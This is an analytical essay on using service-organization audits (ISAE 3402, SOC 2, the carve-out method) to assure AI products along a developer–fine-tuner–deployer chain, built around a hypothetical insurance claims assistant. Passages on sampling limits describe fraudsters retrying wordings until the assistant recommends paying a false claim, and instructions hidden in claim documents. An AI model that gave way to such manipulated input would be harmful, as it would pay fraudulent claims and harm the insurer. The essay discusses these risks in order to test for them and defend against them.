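# Assurance across AI supply chains: the service-organization audit as a template for developers, fine-tuners and deployers

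## Service organizations, their auditors and the AI supply chain

A service organization is a company that performs a task its customers depend on, such as running a payroll, holding investments or processing insurance claims. The customers rely on its controls, the procedures that prevent errors or detect and correct them, but mostly cannot observe those controls at work. In standard accounting practice, an independent auditor examines these controls and writes one report that all the customers can use.

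Products built on artificial intelligence (AI) now reach users through similar chains of companies. One company trains a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which others can build. A second adapts it into a product, often by fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of the intended task. A third uses the product in its own business. Each relies on another company's work without having seen it done. The service-organization audit is a possible template for assurance along such a chain, because accountants have already had to decide how to handle a supplier's own suppliers and the controls that only a customer can run.

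### One report for many readers

Suppose a manufacturer sends its employees' hours and pay rates to a payroll processor every month. The processor calculates the wages, withholds deductions and pays them over to the government, and the manufacturer enters the totals in its accounts. A mistake at the processor becomes a mistake in the manufacturer's accounts. It can also create a debt. The international standard for these reports, ISAE 3402, gives the example in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2010): if the processor pays the deductions late, the interest and penalties can fall on its customer. Yet the controls that would prevent this are, in the words of the PCAOB's *AS 2601*, "physically and operationally separate" from the customer. (The PCAOB, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, regulates the auditors of US listed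 companies.)

The manufacturer can check some of the processor's work itself by comparing the data it sent with the reports that came back, recomputing a sample of the wages and judging whether the total looks reasonable. If these checks work, its auditor may not need to examine the processor at all, according to *Implementing SAS No. 70* (1996), a study from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). How much a customer can check this way depends on who starts the transactions. The study compares two arrangements between a pension plan and a bank's trust department. In a directed trust, the plan tells the bank what to buy and sell, so it can keep its own records and reconcile them with the bank's. In a discretionary trust, the bank makes the investment decisions and the plan learns of them only from the bank, so the plan's auditor will generally need to understand the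 bank's controls.

That auditor could visit the bank and test them. But a bank or a payroll processor may have hundreds of customers, each with an auditor who would like to visit. Judith Sherinsky of the AICPA explained in the Journal of Accountancy's *Replacing SAS 70* (2010) that these visits disrupt the provider's business, so the provider engages one auditor and gives the report to its customers, who pass it to their own auditors. The magazine CFO likewise traces the American standard to data-processing firms that did not want a stream of clients' auditors on their premises. A customer's auditor could do without evidence from the provider, but would then have to check far more of the transactions directly, probably by hand, according to ISACA's *Understanding the New SOC Reports* (2011).

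The payroll processor's auditor does not know each customer's circumstances and so cannot tell whether a given error would matter to the manufacturer. Under ISAE 3402 the auditor therefore judges the controls against the processor's stated objectives. The processor describes its system for "the common needs of a broad range" of customers, so it may leave out something that one of them considers important. The standard partly compensates by requiring the auditor to disclose every deviation found in the tests, even where the controls achieved their objective overall, because a lapse that most customers can ignore may be serious for one.

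Under AS 2601, the manufacturer's auditor must still decide whether the tests in the report are relevant to the manufacturer's own accounts. That auditor remains responsible for the whole opinion on those accounts and cannot share the responsibility with the processor's auditor. If the manufacturer's auditor cannot get enough evidence, from the report or elsewhere, they must qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

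### The parties and the report

In these standards, the payroll processor is the service organization and the manufacturer is a user entity. The service auditor examines the processor at the processor's request. The user auditor is the manufacturer's auditor, who reads the report and decides how far to rely on it. The service auditor must be independent of the processor but need not be independent of every customer. If the processor hands part of its service to another company, such as one that runs its computers, that supplier is a subservice organization.

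A control objective is the result that a set of controls should achieve, stated so that an auditor can test it. Objectives address risks. For example, if the risk is that the processor records a payment in the wrong amount or month, the objective is that it records payments in the correct amount and month.

The report begins with management's description of the service organization's system, which sets out the services, the procedures behind them, the control objectives and the controls. Chris Halterman of Ernst & Young, in the Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011), includes people, procedures and data in the "system" as well as machines. Management also states in writing that the description is fair and the controls are suitable. It needs its own grounds for this statement and cannot rely on the auditor's upcoming tests. If management refuses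 to make the statement, the auditor must withdraw from the engagement, or disclaim an opinion where the law forbids withdrawal.

The auditor's opinion comes next and offers reasonable assurance, which is a high but not absolute level of confidence, expressed positively. The AICPA study separates the auditor's sections from management's so that readers can see that the auditor is responsible for the opinion and the tests, while the company remains responsible for the description.

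A type 1 report covers the design of the controls at a given date. A type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, ordinarily at least six months under ISAE 3402, and lists the auditor's tests with their results. The user auditor can use a type 1 report to plan an audit but not as evidence that the controls worked. A payroll processor whose staff stop following a well-designed approval step in March could still hold a clean type 1 report dated February.

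A separate American numbering, SOC 1 and SOC 2, sorts reports by subject (SOC now stands for System and Organization Controls). SOC 1 covers controls relevant to customers' financial reporting. SOC 2 covers controls over one or more of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and the auditor measures them against published criteria instead of the control objectives used in SOC 1. Either can be type 1 or type 2. Both go to a restricted group of readers who know enough to interpret them, while SOC 3 gives the general public a shorter, less detailed report. None of these reports is a certificate. Sherinsky, in the Journal of Accountancy, called the phrase "SAS 70 certified" a misunderstanding, because a user auditor needs the detail that a certificate would leave out.

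SAS 70 was the first standard to spread the method widely. The AICPA adopted it in 1992 to replace an older standard, SAS 44, and confined it to controls that bear on financial statements. Businesses soon wanted the same assurance about privacy and security. According to ISACA, service organizations used SAS 70 reports for both, and some posted the reports on their websites as a seal of approval. The international board that sets auditing standards then issued ISAE 3402, much of it drawn from SAS 70, for reports on periods ending on or after 15 June 2011. The AICPA replaced SAS 70 from the same date with SSAE 16, which follows ISAE 3402, and moved the instructions for user auditors into a separate standard. It also extended the method beyond financial reporting by creating SOC 2 and SOC 3, with a new set of criteria, for the subjects that SAS 70 had never properly covered. SSAE 18 took over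 for reports dated from 1 May 2017, according to Moss Adams' *AICPA Updates SOC Engagements with SSAE No. 18*. In *What SSAE No. 18 Means for the SOC 1 Reporting World*, the audit firm Schellman found few material changes apart from a heavier emphasis on suppliers. A service organization now has to describe the controls it assumes its suppliers operate, and the auditor reports on how the organization monitors those suppliers. The accounting firm KPMG now lists model reliability, bias and explainability among the risks to consider in SOC examinations of companies that use AI.

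### The AI supply chain

An AI product typically depends on at least four companies. A compute host supplies the machines. A developer trains the foundation model. A fine-tuner, often a company that sells applications to one industry, adapts the model and builds software around it. A deployer puts the product to use, and its employees or customers are the end users. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, by Reed, Austria and colleagues at Queen Mary University of London (2026), describes much the same chain and adds the recipient, who is affected by the system but had no part in producing those effects. In that paper, "deployer" means the fine-tuner and "user" means the company that puts the product to use. Here, as in the European Union's AI Act, the deployer is the company that puts the product to use.

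Knowledge and control are spread across the companies in this chain. Developers know their models' limitations and many of the ways they fail, but not what others will use them for. Fine-tuners are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, yet they shape the model for the settings where it can cause harm. Deployers understand the use best, but may never have heard of a weakness that the developer found long before. Reed and colleagues give several reasons why companies don't learn about risks from one another. Companies withhold information, most likely for commercial confidentiality. Sometimes a company doesn't know that it has created a risk, or the risk comes from the interaction of several companies' work and appears only once the product is in use. Disclosure would solve the first problem but do little for the others, because no company yet has the information to disclose.

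The payroll customer can also check the work it receives more easily than most deployers can. Wages follow from known rules, so anyone with the hours, pay rates and tax tables can recompute them. A deployer can review a sample of an AI product's outputs, but many take judgement to assess, and a sample of ordinary cases is little guide to how the model will behave in an unusual one. In this respect the deployer resembles the pension plan with a discretionary trust, which has to rely on controls inside another company.

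### An insurer's claims assistant

In a hypothetical case, an insurer buys a claims assistant from an application company. The assistant reads a claimant's file, compares it with the policy and recommends paying the claim, refusing it or investigating further. A claims handler at the insurer makes the decision. The application company built the product by fine-tuning a developer's foundation model on past claims, and the model runs on a cloud host's machines.

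Auditors are familiar with claims processing. Sherinsky's own example of a service organization was a firm that processes claims for health insurers under the insurers' rules. The insurers' auditors needed evidence about that firm because its figures went into the insurers' accounts. The assistant could affect the accounts in the same way. It could also do harm that hardly shows in the accounts, for example by recommending against valid claims from people who describe their injuries in unusual words, or by revealing one claimant's medical history in a letter to another.

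The table places each party in its audit role, as seen from the insurer, with the main things it can observe and alter.

| Party in the AI chain | In the example | Audit role | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute host | Cloud provider | Subservice organization | Its machines, networks and access records | Physical and network security |
| Developer | Company that trained the foundation model | Subservice organization | Training methods, test results and known failures of the original model | The original model and its later versions |
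| Fine-tuner | Application company | Service organization | Fine-tuning data, the assistant's instructions, tests of the finished product | The adapted model and the software around it |
| Deployer | Insurer | User entity | Policies, claims, final decisions and complaints | Which claims the assistant handles and who reviews them |
| End user | Claims handler | None separate from the insurer | One file and one recommendation at a time | The decision on that claim |

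The service auditor is the firm the application company hires. It is harder to say who the user auditor would be. In finance there is always one, because an insurer must have its accounts audited and the auditor needs evidence about outsourced work. But that auditor has reason to study the assistant only where it affects the accounts. Anyone reading the report to judge the assistant's safety would have to be on the insurer's own risk staff or be an outside assessor the insurer chooses to hire. The claimant, who bears the consequences of a wrong refusal, has no role in the scheme and would not ordinarily receive the report.

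The roles in the table also depend on which customer relationship is being examined. The PCAOB's *AI 18* (the letters stand for "auditing interpretation") gives the example of a bank's trust department that uses an outside firm for its data processing. The trust department is the service organization and the processing firm is the subservice organization. According to a footnote in ISAE 3402, the service auditor of a company that uses a supplier is itself a user auditor with respect to that supplier. In the insurer's case, the application company's auditor needs evidence about the foundation model and has to read the developer's report, if one exists, much as the insurer's auditor reads the application company's. The application company is a customer of the developer, which is in turn a customer of any cloud provider whose machines it rents. If the insurer bought access to the model directly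 from the developer, the developer would become the service organization.

A large developer may have thousands of application companies as customers and, like the payroll processor, cannot admit all their auditors. The case for a single report is therefore at least as strong at the developer's end of the chain as at the insurer's. The application company's report can either leave the developer's controls out of its description and testing (the carve-out method) or include them (the inclusive method). It can also name controls that the insurer must operate, such as having an experienced handler review every refusal.

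These audit practices all developed around financial accounts. ISAE 3402 does not extend to controls that affect only a customer's "production or quality control", and the wrongful refusal of a valid claim could easily fall into that category. SOC 2 would cover the leaked medical history, as a matter of confidentiality or privacy, more readily than the biased recommendation. Can a method developed for financial accounts be used to establish who must assure what about the safety of the claims assistant?

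## What the auditor tests and against which criteria

Suppose the application company that built the claims assistant hires a service auditor for a type 2 report. ISAE 3402, in the edition of the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, describes the work step by step. It is binding only for examinations that concern financial reporting, but auditors can use it as guidance when they examine other controls under a more general standard, ISAE 3000. An auditor could therefore follow the same steps to examine the assistant's safety. Some of the steps carry over easily, but others depend on things that accounting has and AI so far lacks.

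### From acceptance to opinion

Before accepting the work, the auditor has to decide whether the audit firm is competent to do it, whether suitable criteria exist and whether the scope is wide enough for the report to be useful to customers. Competence means knowledge of the industry, information technology, risk and testing. For the claims assistant, it would also require some understanding of how language models fail, which few accountants will have learned from payroll audits. The company agrees to identify the risks to its control objectives and give the auditor unrestricted access to the relevant staff. If it later asks to narrow the scope, for example by dropping an objective, because the opinion looks likely to be unfavourable, the auditor should refuse.

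Criteria are the benchmarks against which the auditor measures what the company has done. The minimum criteria differ for each part of the opinion.

| Part of the opinion | Minimum criteria in ISAE 3402 | A question for the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Description | It shows how the system works, includes relevant changes during the period and does not omit or distort relevant information | Does it name the foundation model and explain where a person makes the decision? |
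| Design | The company has identified the risks to its objectives, and its controls would contain them if they worked as described | Would the company's tests before release reveal wrong refusals caused by unusual wording? |
| Operation | The company applied the controls consistently throughout the period, and competent people with the right authority carried out the manual ones | Did a qualified reviewer approve every release between January and June? |

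The control objectives are also part of the criteria, and the company usually writes them itself. The auditor must judge whether they are reasonable and complete. In a financial examination, the auditor can compare them with the assertions that underlie all accounts, which are much the same everywhere: the recorded transactions took place, the amounts are right and nothing is missing. There is no equally established list of the ways an AI product can harm people. If the application company promised accuracy on typical claims but had no objective for claimants who describe their injuries in unusual ways, its auditor would have to rely on general judgement to argue that the objectives were incomplete. The auditor would have a firmer basis if a regulator, a user group or a professional body specified the objectives instead, as may happen.

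The auditor next checks that the system described is the one in use. Because asking the staff is not enough, the auditor also has to watch procedures and inspect records, and may follow individual items through the system. In one of the specimen reports in ISAE 3402, a company describes passwords as a protection against unauthorized access. The auditor finds them in two applications but not in two others, and qualifies the opinion. The claims assistant could fail in the same way if the company described a filter that removes medical details from letters but had installed it only for motor claims.

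The auditor then evaluates the design of the controls by identifying the risks that threaten each objective and examining which controls address them. In another specimen report, a company changes its programs without independent approval and has no rule requiring anyone to test the changes. The auditor qualifies the opinion even if staff follow this procedure perfectly, because the procedure itself is inadequate. A weak control does not always lead to a qualified opinion, since another control may cover the same risk.

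For a type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the necessary controls worked by examining how the company applied them, how consistently, and who or what applied them. Good results last year do not justify fewer tests this year. Some controls depend on others. For example, a supervisor at the application company might review each week the recommendations that a monitoring program has flagged as doubtful. The auditor may confirm from the records that the supervisor never missed a week, but the review is of little use if the program fails to flag most of the bad recommendations. The auditor must therefore consider whether to test the program as well.

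An ordinary program that blocks payments above a certain limit applies the same rule to every payment, so an auditor who has checked its design, its installation and the controls over changes to it may need little further evidence that it worked all year. A language model's output, however, can vary with small differences in wording, and even when the input is identical. If the filter on the insurer's letters is a language model, seeing it remove one diagnosis is weak evidence that it will remove the next.

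A deviation is an instance in which a control did not work as it should. Auditors investigate the cause and decide whether the deviation rate is acceptable, whether to test further, or whether the control has failed. They may treat a deviation found in a sample as a one-off only in extremely rare circumstances, after extra work has made them highly certain that the rest of the population is unaffected. If they cannot test an item by any suitable procedure, they count it as a deviation. The report lists the deviations and the sample size.

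The auditor must modify the opinion if the description is unfair, the design is unsuitable, the controls did not operate effectively, or there is too little evidence to tell. A qualified opinion makes an exception for a stated matter, an adverse opinion is unfavourable as a whole, and an auditor who disclaims gives no opinion.

### Controls and outcomes

A clean opinion on the assistant's controls would not cover its recommendations. ISAE 3402 treats a report on customers' actual transactions or balances as a separate kind of engagement, outside its scope. Its specimen opinions also include a warning that controls may not prevent or detect every error and may fail later even if they worked in the past.

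The control objectives connect the two. If the controls were well designed and worked throughout the period, the reader has reasonable assurance that the company achieved its stated objectives. How much this reveals about outcomes depends on how the objectives are worded. The application company might choose the objective "a qualified reviewer approves each version before release". An auditor can test this from the approval records, but the company could meet it for every version even if the assistant regularly recommended refusing valid claims. The insurer would learn more from the objective "the assistant does not recommend refusing valid claims", but the auditor would then need grounds to believe that the company's controls are enough to ensure this.

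In payroll, a company's checks give good grounds for believing that wrong payments are rare, because recomputing the wages will expose most of them. With a language model, concluding from the company's tests that harmful outputs are rare requires empirical support, which somebody has to provide by examining outputs. For rare harms, this means examining many more outputs than auditors usually do.

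### What a sample can show

If the true deviation rate in a large population is *p* and the auditor draws *n* items at random, the chance of finding no deviations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with a clean sample at 90% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 10%. For 25 items, *p* = 1 − 0.1^(1/25), or about 8.8%. An auditor who examines 25 approvals and finds no defects can therefore say with 90% confidence that fewer than 8.8% of the approvals in the population were defective.

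The figure of 25 is an illustration, since auditors adjust the sample size to the control, how often it operates and how many deviations they expect. For many controls, a bound of this size is good enough. A missing approval is not itself a harm, most unapproved releases would probably have passed review anyway, and a later control may catch a release that should have failed.

A harmful output is different, because it may be the very harm that the controls exist to prevent. If the assistant makes 500,000 recommendations a year and one in 10,000 is seriously wrong, 50 claimants suffer. A random sample of 25 recommendations would have a 0.25% chance of including at least one of these errors. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the auditor needs 29,956 trials without a failure, the point at which (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ falls to 5%. If one trial fails, the number needed rises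 to roughly 47,000.

| Trials, all without failure | Upper bound at 90% confidence | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.8% | 11.3% |
| 900 | 0.26% | 0.33% |
| 30,000 | 0.008% | 0.01% |

Running 30,000 trials on a language model is not especially hard, but judging them is harder because a person or another model must decide whether each recommendation was wrong. If the judge misses half of the harmful outputs, 30,000 apparent successes show only that the rate of harmful outputs is below one in 5,000. Software may help with the volume. *Modernizing Assurance* (2026), by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, lists testing entire populations of transactions among the uses of AI in SOC examinations. Testing all of last year's claims would remove the sampling error for that year, but it would not test next year's claims.

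All these figures assume that the sample represents the uses the conclusion will cover. Under ISAE 3402, every item in the population must have a chance of selection, and an auditor who picks particular items instead cannot project the results to the rest. The auditor can draw at random from a year of past approvals, because that population is fixed, but not from future claims. If the test cases come from a quiet year and a flood then brings thousands of claims of a kind the assistant has rarely handled, the old bound may no longer hold.

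Hostile users violate the assumption more seriously. A fraudster who wants the assistant to recommend paying a false claim tries one wording after another until one works, then uses it again and perhaps passes it on. If each attempt independently had a one in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts would give the fraudster a 63% chance of at least one success. With a wording that works reliably, the failure rate on the fraudster's claims could approach 100%, while the auditor's calculation would still be correct for the ordinary claims in the sample. Payroll systems face fraud too, but they accept a few fixed kinds of data, such as hours and pay rates, while the assistant accepts almost anything a claimant can write.

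Testers can search for failures as an attacker would. This is a better way to find weaknesses, but it does not yield a failure rate for ordinary use. If they find none, they can report only that people with their skill, time and access did not find a way in.

### SOC 2 criteria for AI in 2026

For the claims assistant, the more likely American report is SOC 2. As of December 2026, none of the published criteria in force were written specifically for AI. The AICPA last revised the material in 2022, when it updated the "points of focus", which are notes on matters to consider under each criterion. According to the accounting firm EY (2022), it left the criteria themselves unchanged. Companies do not have to address every point of focus. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that the company and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion.

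Auditors therefore have to fit AI into general criteria. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* advises companies to add AI risks to their existing SOC 2 framework, which is based on a model of internal control from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). COSO's own 2026 report on generative AI identifies seven risks and deliberately leaves out traditional matters such as network security, according to TSCPA's *Considering Recent COSO Guidance*, an article from a state society of accountants. Auditors can also draw on the Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue of AI controls or ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, but the SOC 2 criteria don't require them all to use the same sources.

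The scope varies as well. The five SOC 2 subjects allow 31 possible combinations before the auditor has chosen any evidence.

Suppose the insurer is comparing two claims assistants, each with a clean SOC 2 report. One auditor examined only security and tested who could reach the servers and the claims data. The other also examined processing integrity, and inspected the results of accuracy tests for each type of claim and the monthly checks for declining performance. Only the second report contains evidence about wrong recommendations. An insurer that asks only whether each supplier has a clean SOC 2 report will not notice this difference.

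The AICPA has proposed to fill part of this gap. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026), published on 29 October, describes a draft with new points of focus for AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation (inputs written to make a model misbehave) and data poisoning (corruption of a model's training data). Others cover training data management, disclosure of AI-generated outputs and the risks of automated decisions. The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although auditors may adopt them earlier. Reports under the old criteria could therefore circulate well into 2028. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that in November the AICPA also proposed new criteria for the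 description of the system.

The draft would give auditors a common list of AI matters to consider, making it harder for a company to overlook its failure to monitor its model. Reports might still not be comparable, because if points of focus remain optional, two companies could satisfy the same criterion with quite different controls. The topics Umesh lists also don't include a tolerable rate of harmful outputs, so the company and its auditor would still have to decide how much testing is enough.

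Two other AICPA projects in 2026 address only part of the problem. In February, AICPA (2026) announced proposed changes to its general attestation standards, partly to deal with newer subjects such as sustainability, digital assets and cybersecurity. These standards govern how auditors work and do not define an acceptable AI system. In October, it published guidance on AI for auditors of financial statements. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the guidance advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting, whether directly or through other parts of the business. That advice would help the auditor of the insurer's accounts notice the claims assistant, but it gives the application company's auditor no safety criteria.

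The AICPA went further in October, when it joined a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), to offer what they describe as the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) explains that the offering combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, the start-up's standard for AI agents. AIUC-1 dates from 2025 and has more than 50 controls in six areas, including safety and reliability. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* cautions that the weight of a certificate will depend on how AIUC governs the scheme and whether the market accepts it. The word "certification" is also awkward because SOC 2 is not one, as Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, points out in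 the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (April 2026).

AIUC-1 includes tests of what a system does, which a report on controls may lack. KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its AI products had earned the certificate after more than 900 technical tests. They covered, among other things, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), unsafe content and prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material that a model reads). The tests provide evidence about the product's behaviour, but they do not show that failures are rarer than one in 10,000. Even if the product had passed 900 trials drawn at random from ordinary use, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about one in 300 at 95% confidence, and tests aimed at known weaknesses are not a random sample of ordinary use.

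### The quality of SOC examinations

With no AI criteria in force, the AI content of a SOC 2 report depends heavily on the auditor's willingness to study the specific product. Some members of the profession doubt that all SOC auditors do this even for ordinary systems. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (February 2026), members of the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group criticized companies that sell software for preparing these reports. Dozens of these vendors now exist, and some promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours. Most are not licensed accounting firms and cannot sign a report, so they refer clients to firms that can, or build networks of firms to do the work. In their marketing, they sometimes allude to thousands of reports a year.

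Sean Linton, who chairs the working group, said that speed may reduce quality and objectivity. Terry O'Brien of Schellman, another member, described sets of reports that were identical except for the client's logo. A rushed auditor may also rely too much on asking the client questions, although inquiry alone is never enough under ISAE 3402. Pawlicki said in the Journal of Accountancy that some vendors reportedly promise clean opinions and draft standard reports, which accountants then sign without doing an examination. She added that most service organizations and accounting firms behave properly.

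An auditor's independence can be at risk even without fraud. An auditor who depends on a vendor for clients has a reason not to disappoint it. The vendor's contract may limit the auditor's say over scope and timing, restrict access to evidence or make it harder to report deficiencies. The danger is greatest if the vendor has already promised the client a good result. An auditor in that position might hesitate to ask for another month to test the claims assistant on unusual files.

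The vendors reply that their tools benefit the companies examined and their customers by making SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. Their critics accept part of this. A tool can collect evidence directly from a client's systems, so staff no longer have to submit dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets, and Linton welcomed the technology as long as quality does not suffer. For a small application company, a cheaper examination may be the only one it can afford. Several of the critics also work for firms that compete with the cheap providers, which gives them a commercial interest, and neither side gives figures for how many reports are defective. But identical risk assessments for different businesses are a bad sign regardless of who points them out, because a standard template written for cloud storage, for example, would contain nothing about a model that recommends refusing claims.

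The AICPA has responded through peer review, in which one accounting firm inspects the work of another. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a May 2026 alert in which the AICPA warned reviewers that one engagement file is often too few to reveal the problem. Reviewers should now ask about the firm's software, its ties to vendors and whether its timetables are reasonable. If the risk looks high, they may select several engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's. An engagement is "nonconforming" if the auditor has not adapted the work to the client's risks and the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across engagements. The firm may then have to change its quality management or pay an outsider to review its finished work.

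AICPA staff also planned to begin contacting the leaders of reviews at firms that perform SOC 2 work on 1 June 2026, and subject experts were to keep checking some of the reviewers' conclusions. The AICPA is also considering a SOC Quality Center. Member firms could display their membership as a mark of quality.

Comparing five reports is a sensible way to catch copying, which is hard to see in any one of them. But it works only for firms enrolled in peer review, and Pawlicki acknowledged that some people who sign reports are not enrolled or not even licensed. Peer review also tests whether auditors followed professional standards. An auditor could write a careful, individual report on the claims assistant after testing 25 approvals but no refused claims, and a peer reviewer might have no SOC 2 criterion for AI for faulting the work.

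## The carve-out method: leaving the supplier's controls out

The application company did not train the model inside its claims assistant, so its report has to deal with the controls of the company that did. Under PCAOB guidance, the application company, not its auditor, chooses how. According to Linford & Co, an audit firm that performs SOC 2 examinations, companies typically carve out their AI vendors, which means leaving the vendors' controls out of the report.

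### Drawing the boundary

Suppose the payroll processor rents its computers from a data centre. To carve the data centre out, the processor describes what the data centre does in enough detail for customers' auditors to judge how much depends on it. The processor then states that the report omits the data centre's control objectives and controls, and contains only the objectives the processor intends to achieve with its own controls.

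Some objectives depend on controls at both the processor and its supplier. The processor cannot keep intruders away from payroll records if anyone can walk into the data centre and remove a disk. It must therefore list the controls it assumes the data centre operates, which accountants call complementary subservice organization controls. Typical examples are controls over the completeness and accuracy of the supplier's processing, or of the reports it sends back. The accounting firm Schneider Downs says the listed controls must be specific to the service. The processor must also state that it can achieve the objective only if the supplier's controls are well designed and, for a type 2 report, worked throughout the period.

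The processor then describes how it monitors the data centre. Finally, the auditor summarizes the supplier's role and states where the testing stopped. In the PCAOB's specimen report on a bank's trust department, the auditor writes, "Our examination did not extend to controls of the computer processing service organization."

The resulting opinion is conditional. The auditor gives assurance that the processor did its share of the work, and the reader has to find out elsewhere whether the data centre did the rest.

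The carve-out method works only if the company identifies the supplier. Linford & Co has seen companies list their cloud host and payment processor as subservice organizations but miss the provider of the AI model that ran their core analytics. If the supplier's work is significant and the company does not disclose it, the auditor may have to issue a qualified or adverse opinion. But the auditor has to discover the omission first, and employees sometimes adopt AI tools without telling anyone. Linford & Co suggests checking the bills. A company that pays for three times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as its documented uses should need probably has an undocumented use.

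Under the PCAOB's guidance, a company ordinarily needs to describe only the supplier's function, although it may name the supplier if it thinks the name would matter to customers. For the claims assistant, the name would matter a great deal, because an insurer that knows only that the product uses "a general-purpose language model from an outside provider" cannot look up that model's known failures or ask for the right report.

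### Monitoring the supplier

Under a carve-out, the application company must still oversee the developer. The definition in ISAE 3402 (Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition) excludes the supplier's controls but includes the company's own monitoring of the supplier in both the description and the auditor's work. Monitoring may include reading an assurance report on the supplier. If the application company describes an annual review of the developer's report as one of its controls, and its auditor finds that the latest report arrived in April and nobody opened it, that is a deviation.

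Linford & Co lists several other controls that an auditor can test without access to the developer. The company can keep an inventory of the AI tools it uses and record what would stop working if each became unavailable. It can watch for new model versions, discontinued features and changes in the developer's policies. It can also set a normal range for the product's results, set up alerts for results outside that range, and keep evidence that a person responded to each alert.

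The last of these controls would catch some failures of the claims assistant but offers little protection against rare harms. The assistant makes 500,000 recommendations a year, or about 9,600 a week. Suppose it normally recommends refusing 8% of claims and the company sets an alert for any week below 7% or above 9%. A faulty new model version would have to add about 96 refusals in a week to set off the alert. The control is worth having because a changed model can easily shift the refusal rate by several points. But if one recommendation in 10,000 contains a serious error, that is about one a week, and even a tenfold increase would probably not set off the alert.

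A company should also have a fallback in case the supplier withdraws the model. Linford & Co points to OpenAI's decision in March 2026 to shut down Sora, its video generator, 15 months after launch. Linford & Co does not consider a written fallback plan a control if no one has tried it. However, auditors may not have to report that a plan is missing. The PCAOB's guidance, which concerns financial reporting, does not require auditors to report a weakness that could affect only future periods, and it gives inadequate disaster recovery plans as an example. A SOC 2 examination that includes availability would give the auditor more reason to ask about a fallback plan.

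### Three assumed controls for the developer

Suppose the application company sets two objectives: every version of the assistant in use must have passed the company's tests, and instructions hidden in a claimant's documents must not change a recommendation. The company cannot meet either objective without the developer, so it carves the developer out and lists three controls it assumes the developer has in place.

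| Assumed developer control | Sufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer gives 30 days' written notice before it changes or withdraws a model version | An auditor draws a sample of changes from the developer's release log and finds a dated notice for each | A promise of notice in the contract |
| Only authorized staff can alter a finished model, and the developer confirms that the model it delivers is the one it tested | An auditor tests access rights over a period and compares the digital fingerprints of tested and delivered files | A written policy on model security |
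| The developer tests each version for obedience to hidden instructions and withholds any version above a stated failure rate | The method and results for the version inside the assistant, with records showing that the release decision followed the limit | A single safety score, or results for an earlier version |

Testing the notice control is ordinary audit work, except that the auditor should start from the release log. An auditor who started from the notices and matched each one to a change would miss any change the developer made without notice.

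The access control is close to what auditors examine in a SOC 2 report on security. A developer with such a report may already have most of the evidence, if the auditor's tests covered the systems that store finished models and not just the office network.

The test for hidden instructions is harder to rely on. The developer may have run it on web pages and emails, while the assistant reads medical reports and repair estimates. Fine-tuning may also have changed the model's behaviour since the test. Good evidence from the developer would show that the model was sound before fine-tuning, but the application company would still have to repeat the test on the finished product, using claims files.

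All three controls are specific enough for an auditor to test, unlike an assumption that the developer "maintains appropriate safety practices", which would also fall short of the specificity Schneider Downs describes. But listing a control does not oblige the developer to operate it, and the developer may not know it is listed. Under ISAE 3402, the application company must give its auditor access to relevant service agreements. If those agreements allow the developer to change the model without notice, the auditor has reason to question a design that depends on 30 days' warning.

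### Stacking the reports

A reader who wants assurance about the whole product has to collect a report for each carved-out supplier and fit them together. The reader starts with the application company's report, listing the suppliers and the controls the company assumes they operate, and then compares that list with the developer's report. For the claims assistant, the comparison might turn out like this.

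| Point to match | Application company's report | Developer's report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | The assistant uses the developer's service for businesses | The auditor examined that service | The reports match |
| Objectives | Assumes tests for hidden instructions | Security and confidentiality only | There is no evidence for this control |
| Period | January to December 2026 | October 2025 to September 2026 | The last three months lack evidence |
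| Exceptions | Assumes notice of every model change | 2 of 25 sampled changes went out without notice | The reader should ask which versions changed |
| Customer's duties | No control over access keys | Customers must replace their access keys every 90 days | The reader should ask whether the application company does so |

Both reports could carry clean opinions despite the two missing notices. The omission would still matter to the insurer if one of the notices concerned the model inside the assistant. The period each report covers is a common difficulty with stacked reports, especially when the product changes often. As the access keys show, the developer also relies on assumptions about its customer.

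The reader then repeats the exercise for the developer's own suppliers. If the developer has carved out its cloud host, the developer's report will include another list of assumed controls, perhaps over physical access to the machines, and the reader needs the host's report to check them. The reader can stop at a supplier that matters little. Under the PCAOB's guidance for user auditors, how much a supplier matters depends mainly on how closely the parties' work interacts and on the nature and importance of the transactions.

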